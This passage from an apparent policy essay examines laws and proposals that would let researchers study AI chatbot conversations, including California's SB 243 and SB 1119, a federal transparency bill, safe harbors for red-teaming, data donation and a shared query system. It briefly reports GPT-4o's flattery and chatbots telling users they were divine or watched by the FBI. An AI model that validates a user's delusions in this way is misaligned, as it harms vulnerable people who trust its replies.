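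Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026, and both take effect in January 2027. Oregon requires a public report each year, and Washington requires companies to post the number of referrals on their websites and in their apps. By mid-2026 at least eleven states had companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). If other states also require referral counts, companies could publish many figures without showing how their chatbots treat people in distress.

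Reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for problems, especially if lawyers for injured users will read the results. Meyer and others raised a similar concern after the Facebook experiment. A company that must disclose only the harm it happens to find can avoid disclosure by not investigating. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring every company to measure the same thing, so that failing to measure is a violation. SB 243 goes partway, because it requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not require companies to report the measurements.

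### Audits and children's chats

California's second law, SB 1119, goes further but protects only children. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law, named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to a threat of self-harm.

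The bill also included a role for researchers as of late June, when lawmakers could still change it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Independent auditors would inspect each company every year and send a confidential report to the state's attorney general. By January 2028, the attorney general would have to set up a process for researchers to get "anonymized and aggregated audit data". Companies would also have to assess risks to children based on data from actual use, and outsiders could report incidents through a public system.

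The bill defined qualified researchers broadly. Under the version that the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) summarized in June, someone could qualify through a university, a nonprofit or relevant expertise, so a small nonprofit without an ethics board could apply. But a professor who wants to read chats about self-harm would get summaries of an auditor's findings, limited to what the auditor had decided to test.

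Industry groups objected to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements too prescriptive, and a startup group said they would burden small companies most. Small companies have fewer lawyers and engineers to spare, but their companion apps can still do serious harm. Lawmakers could keep the duties and reduce the expense by letting small companies use a standard audit.

The June text also shows how protecting children's privacy can conflict with research. A chatbot would delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let it remember them. That would protect children from leaks and from profiling by companies. But if a child died, the family and investigators might find nothing left on the company's servers. An auditor who arrived a month later could test the chatbot but couldn't read what it had told most children. Companies could preserve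 some evidence by counting warning signs before deleting the conversations, but only for harms they already knew to look for.

A federal bill from April 2026 would have the National Science Foundation study how chatbots affect children's mental health, relationships and social development, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, *CHATBOT Act* (2026). The researchers would need children's chats to do this thoroughly, and hardly any are available.

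### A right of access in American law

The closest American proposal to Article 40 is the U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), which Democratic senator Chris Coons and Republican senator Bill Cassidy have introduced more than once. Under the 2023 text, a researcher at an American university or nonprofit would first need IRB approval or confirmation that the study didn't require it. She would then apply to the NSF, which would judge the project's scientific merit and decide what data it needed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set the privacy and security rules, which could require the company to provide a secure environment.

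The company could appeal if it couldn't supply the data, if access would seriously endanger security or users' privacy, or if the FTC's safeguards were inadequate. If it still withheld the data, the researcher could sue. She could also keep enough information for other scientists to repeat her work with the agencies' approval, whereas Ireland's regulator doesn't let researchers share platform data even with peer reviewers. Several teams could apply together for a series of projects, which would spread the cost of lawyers and security staff.

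The 2023 bill doesn't seem to cover chatbots. It applies to services that "primarily" let users interact with other users' content and that deliver ads to them, and most people use ChatGPT to talk to the chatbot itself. Congress could add chatbots to the definition, but it would also have to reconsider the threshold of 50 million monthly users in the United States. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, had more than 20 million users in total in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so a law with that threshold would have missed it.

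Companies would probably cite trade secrets as well as privacy as reasons not to share chats. Nicholas explains that competitors could use a chatbot's replies to build a cheaper copy. That is a good reason not to post millions of chats online, but a weaker reason not to let a professor study 10,000 of them in a secure environment. A competitor can already collect replies by opening an account and asking questions. Users' own messages are harder to get and could reveal which features customers want, so a contract should forbid commercial use, as the 2023 bill did.

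The government's role is a harder problem. The FTC would check each paper for personal information and trade secrets before publication, and no court could review the agencies' decisions on which projects to approve. An administration that disliked a subject could reject applications to study it or delay the papers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research reports that its members already face targeted cuts in US government funding. Court appeals and a deadline for the FTC's review would reduce this risk while keeping the privacy check.

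Coons and Cassidy reintroduced the act as S. 3292 on December 1, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, lists the American Psychological Association and Mozilla among the bill's supporters and still describes it as a bill about social media.

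### Protecting researchers and donors

A safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits or account bans if they follow set rules, but it doesn't require a company to hand over anything. Shayne Longpre of MIT and his co-authors proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In the legal part of the proposal, companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly. A technical part protects those people's accounts, because a company can stop a project without a lawsuit if it closes the researcher's account.

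Criminals could pose as researchers to keep their accounts open, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. They reported that OpenAI had extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft. But Davidson and colleagues found that companies' terms still often forbade such testing in late 2025. A researcher therefore has to work out whether a separate company policy overrides the contract she accepted.

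A safe harbor for testing would have let outsiders probe GPT-4o without fear of losing their accounts, but it wouldn't have given them other people's conversations. Researchers need users to donate those. Nicholas proposed that companies add a "Share your data with researchers" option, and that lawmakers protect tools that copy chats with the user's permission but without the company's. Facebook's shutdown of the Ad Observatory shows why such tools need legal protection. The Coons–Cassidy bill would protect some automated collection of public information from platforms, but its safe harbor is also written for social media and wouldn't clearly cover a browser extension that copies a user's ChatGPT history.

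Users can already download their ChatGPT history and send it to a researcher, so a donation button would mainly save them effort. That could matter a great deal for people in distress and for those who aren't comfortable with computers. But it might also make donating too easy, since someone could share years of messages about a spouse or a child without rereading them. The tool could let users choose particular conversations or dates, and it could remove names before anything left their account. It should also give users time to change their minds. A law that protects donation tools can increase the number of donors but can't make them representative of all users.

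### Letting companies share

Companies that want to share chats need legal protection too. The Stored Communications Act may bar them from sending chats to a professor without users' consent, but Congress could add an exception for approved studies. A 2023 bill in Congress would instead bar lawsuits against a company over data it released under the bill to an approved researcher. Nicholas suggested more limited regulations that would let companies test privacy-protecting ways of sharing data without legal repercussions.

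An exception could weaken the Act's protection for everyone if police or private litigants used researchers to get around it. The 2023 bill addressed part of this problem by forbidding government bodies from seeking the data from researchers. An exception for chats would need to apply the same rule to lawyers in civil cases, since courts have already ordered OpenAI to give its opponents millions of logs.

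Removing the legal risk would also test how much of companies' refusal to share data it explains, since any company that still refused would need another reason. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a paper on access to social media data, suggests that platforms have little incentive to share data when the findings might make them look bad.

### Sending the question to the data

The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a shared system that researchers could query across many chatbots. It argues that today's partnerships are temporary, depend on personal contacts and may discourage researchers from publishing unflattering results. A joint system would also remove an excuse for companies that may be unwilling to open their data while their competitors keep theirs closed.

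Its main model is Sentinel, a system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor the safety of medicines. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. If the FDA suspects, for example, that a new drug causes internal bleeding, Sentinel sends each organization the same program, which counts how many patients took the drug and how many of those bled. The records stay with the organizations, which send back only the results for the FDA to combine.

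In a version for chats, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all answer the same question, such as how often a chatbot agrees when a user claims to have received a secret mission. Each company would run the same instructions on a random sample of its chats and return the totals. Using one definition would prevent discrepancies like the one between the two counts of coding in WildChat.

But the insurers that supply Sentinel's data don't make the drug, so they have little reason to hide the bleeding, whereas OpenAI would be reporting on its own product. OpenAI could also make an honest mistake, as Facebook did with its link data, and outsiders might not notice. An independent operator could check the company's results by adding test conversations with known answers and by having approved reviewers read a small sample of real ones. Sentinel's investigators have checked some of its results against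 patients' medical charts.

The center also points to UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers anywhere study their data. A similar project for chatbots could recruit volunteers who donate their chats for years and regularly answer questions about sleep, loneliness and mental health. Researchers could then see whether someone's delusions began before or after the long conversations. Recruitment would be the weak point. Only about one in twenty people invited to UK Biobank joined, and they were healthier than average. People developing delusions may be even less likely to sign up, though some who joined while well would become ill later.

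Its third model, the European Genome-phenome Archive, stores genetic and medical data from thousands of studies. A researcher applies for a particular dataset, and a committee checks that the planned use fits what the participants agreed to. A similar archive could hold chats that university teams have already collected, including the long excerpts that Moore and colleagues withheld, so that approved researchers could check the teams' results. Setting it up would be much easier than persuading every AI company to join a network, but it would contain only the chats that researchers had been able to get.

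None of these systems exists for chatbots yet. In 2026, the Center for Humane Technology was still asking researchers what data they needed, and it concedes that its preferred version depends on companies' willingness to take part. Sentinel, by contrast, came from a 2007 law in which Congress required the FDA to develop a system for monitoring drugs with data from many sources.

### Faster and more predictable ethics review

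Federal guidance could make IRB decisions on chat logs more consistent without any change in the law. OHRP could publish worked examples, as it has for other kinds of data, showing when free text counts as identifiable and how to treat relatives a user describes. It could also explain what researchers should do if they find a recent threat of suicide. University offices could then clear routine studies quickly and spend their time on difficult ones. If HHS revises the Common Rule, the revision could go further than guidance.

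Universities can also avoid reviewing the same project several times. The Common Rule already requires most federally funded studies at several American institutions to use a single IRB. UK Biobank has a general ethics approval that covers most research on its data, so approved users don't usually need a separate one. A chat archive could work the same way, with one board setting the conditions for everyone. Sentinel's safety monitoring doesn't need IRB review because HHS treats it as a public health activity, not as research. This offers a precedent for monitoring chatbot harms.

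Faster review could let a harmful study through. The Zurich researchers who deceived Reddit users needed closer supervision, which a checklist probably would not have provided. But they were experimenting on people, whereas a study of stored chats mainly risks a breach of privacy. Guidance can require a short form for studies of de-identified logs in a secure environment and a full review for covert experiments. Researchers who recruit data donors would benefit most, since they face the most review. Calo's consumer subject review boards would add scrutiny inside companies without giving outsiders any data.

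### Could outsiders have measured delusions by mid-2025?

Chatbot-related delusions are a test of how much each proposal would have helped with a new harm. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery in late April 2025. By July, a California legislative committee's analysis of SB 243 described chatbots that had told people they were divine or that the FBI was watching them. The analysis cited the news site Futurism because no company had published figures. The table assumes that each measure had been in force since January 2025 and had applied to ChatGPT.

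| Proposal | What outsiders would have had by mid-2025 | Could they have measured delusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Published usage statistics | totals for agreed topics | only if someone had already listed delusions |
| SB 243 | suicide referrals for 2024 | no |
| SB 1119, as of June 2026 | audit summaries about children | no, since most known cases involved adults |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | a pending application | probably not in time |
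| Safe harbor for testing | evidence of how GPT-4o answered delusional messages | the chatbot's behavior, but not the number of people affected |
| Protected donation, with a large standing panel | chats that researchers could read | roughly |
| Research exception to the Stored Communications Act | whatever OpenAI chose to share | only with its cooperation |
| Shared query system | counts from a large random sample | yes, if someone asked and could check the answers |
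| Common IRB guidance | quicker approval | no |

A donation panel could have produced the first rough estimate. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a panel the size of Rutgers University's, with 65,689 adults, would include about 46 such people if its members were typical, though the count would usually vary by chance between 32 and 60. Researchers could have read all of those users' chats within weeks and removed the false alarms. The Rutgers panel didn't need OpenAI's permission, but it began collecting chats in July 2025, just too late for this test.

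A shared query system would have been more precise. In a random sample of one million users, about 700 would show signs of a crisis. If the software flagged all of them, plus one in 2,000 healthy users, it would add 500 false alarms. Reviewers who read the chats of 200 randomly chosen flagged users could estimate that there were roughly 620 to 780 real cases. Without that review, they might report all 1,200 flagged users as real cases, a figure 70% too high.

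The larger sample would also make a change easier to detect. If the GPT-4o update had raised the weekly rate by a seventh, the panel's expected count would have risen from 46 to about 53, which could easily be chance. The query system's expected count would have risen from 700 to 800, which is unlikely to be chance. Even then, researchers would have known only that more users showed signs of psychosis or mania. To find out whether ChatGPT had made those users ill, they would have needed to know how the users were doing before they started talking to it.
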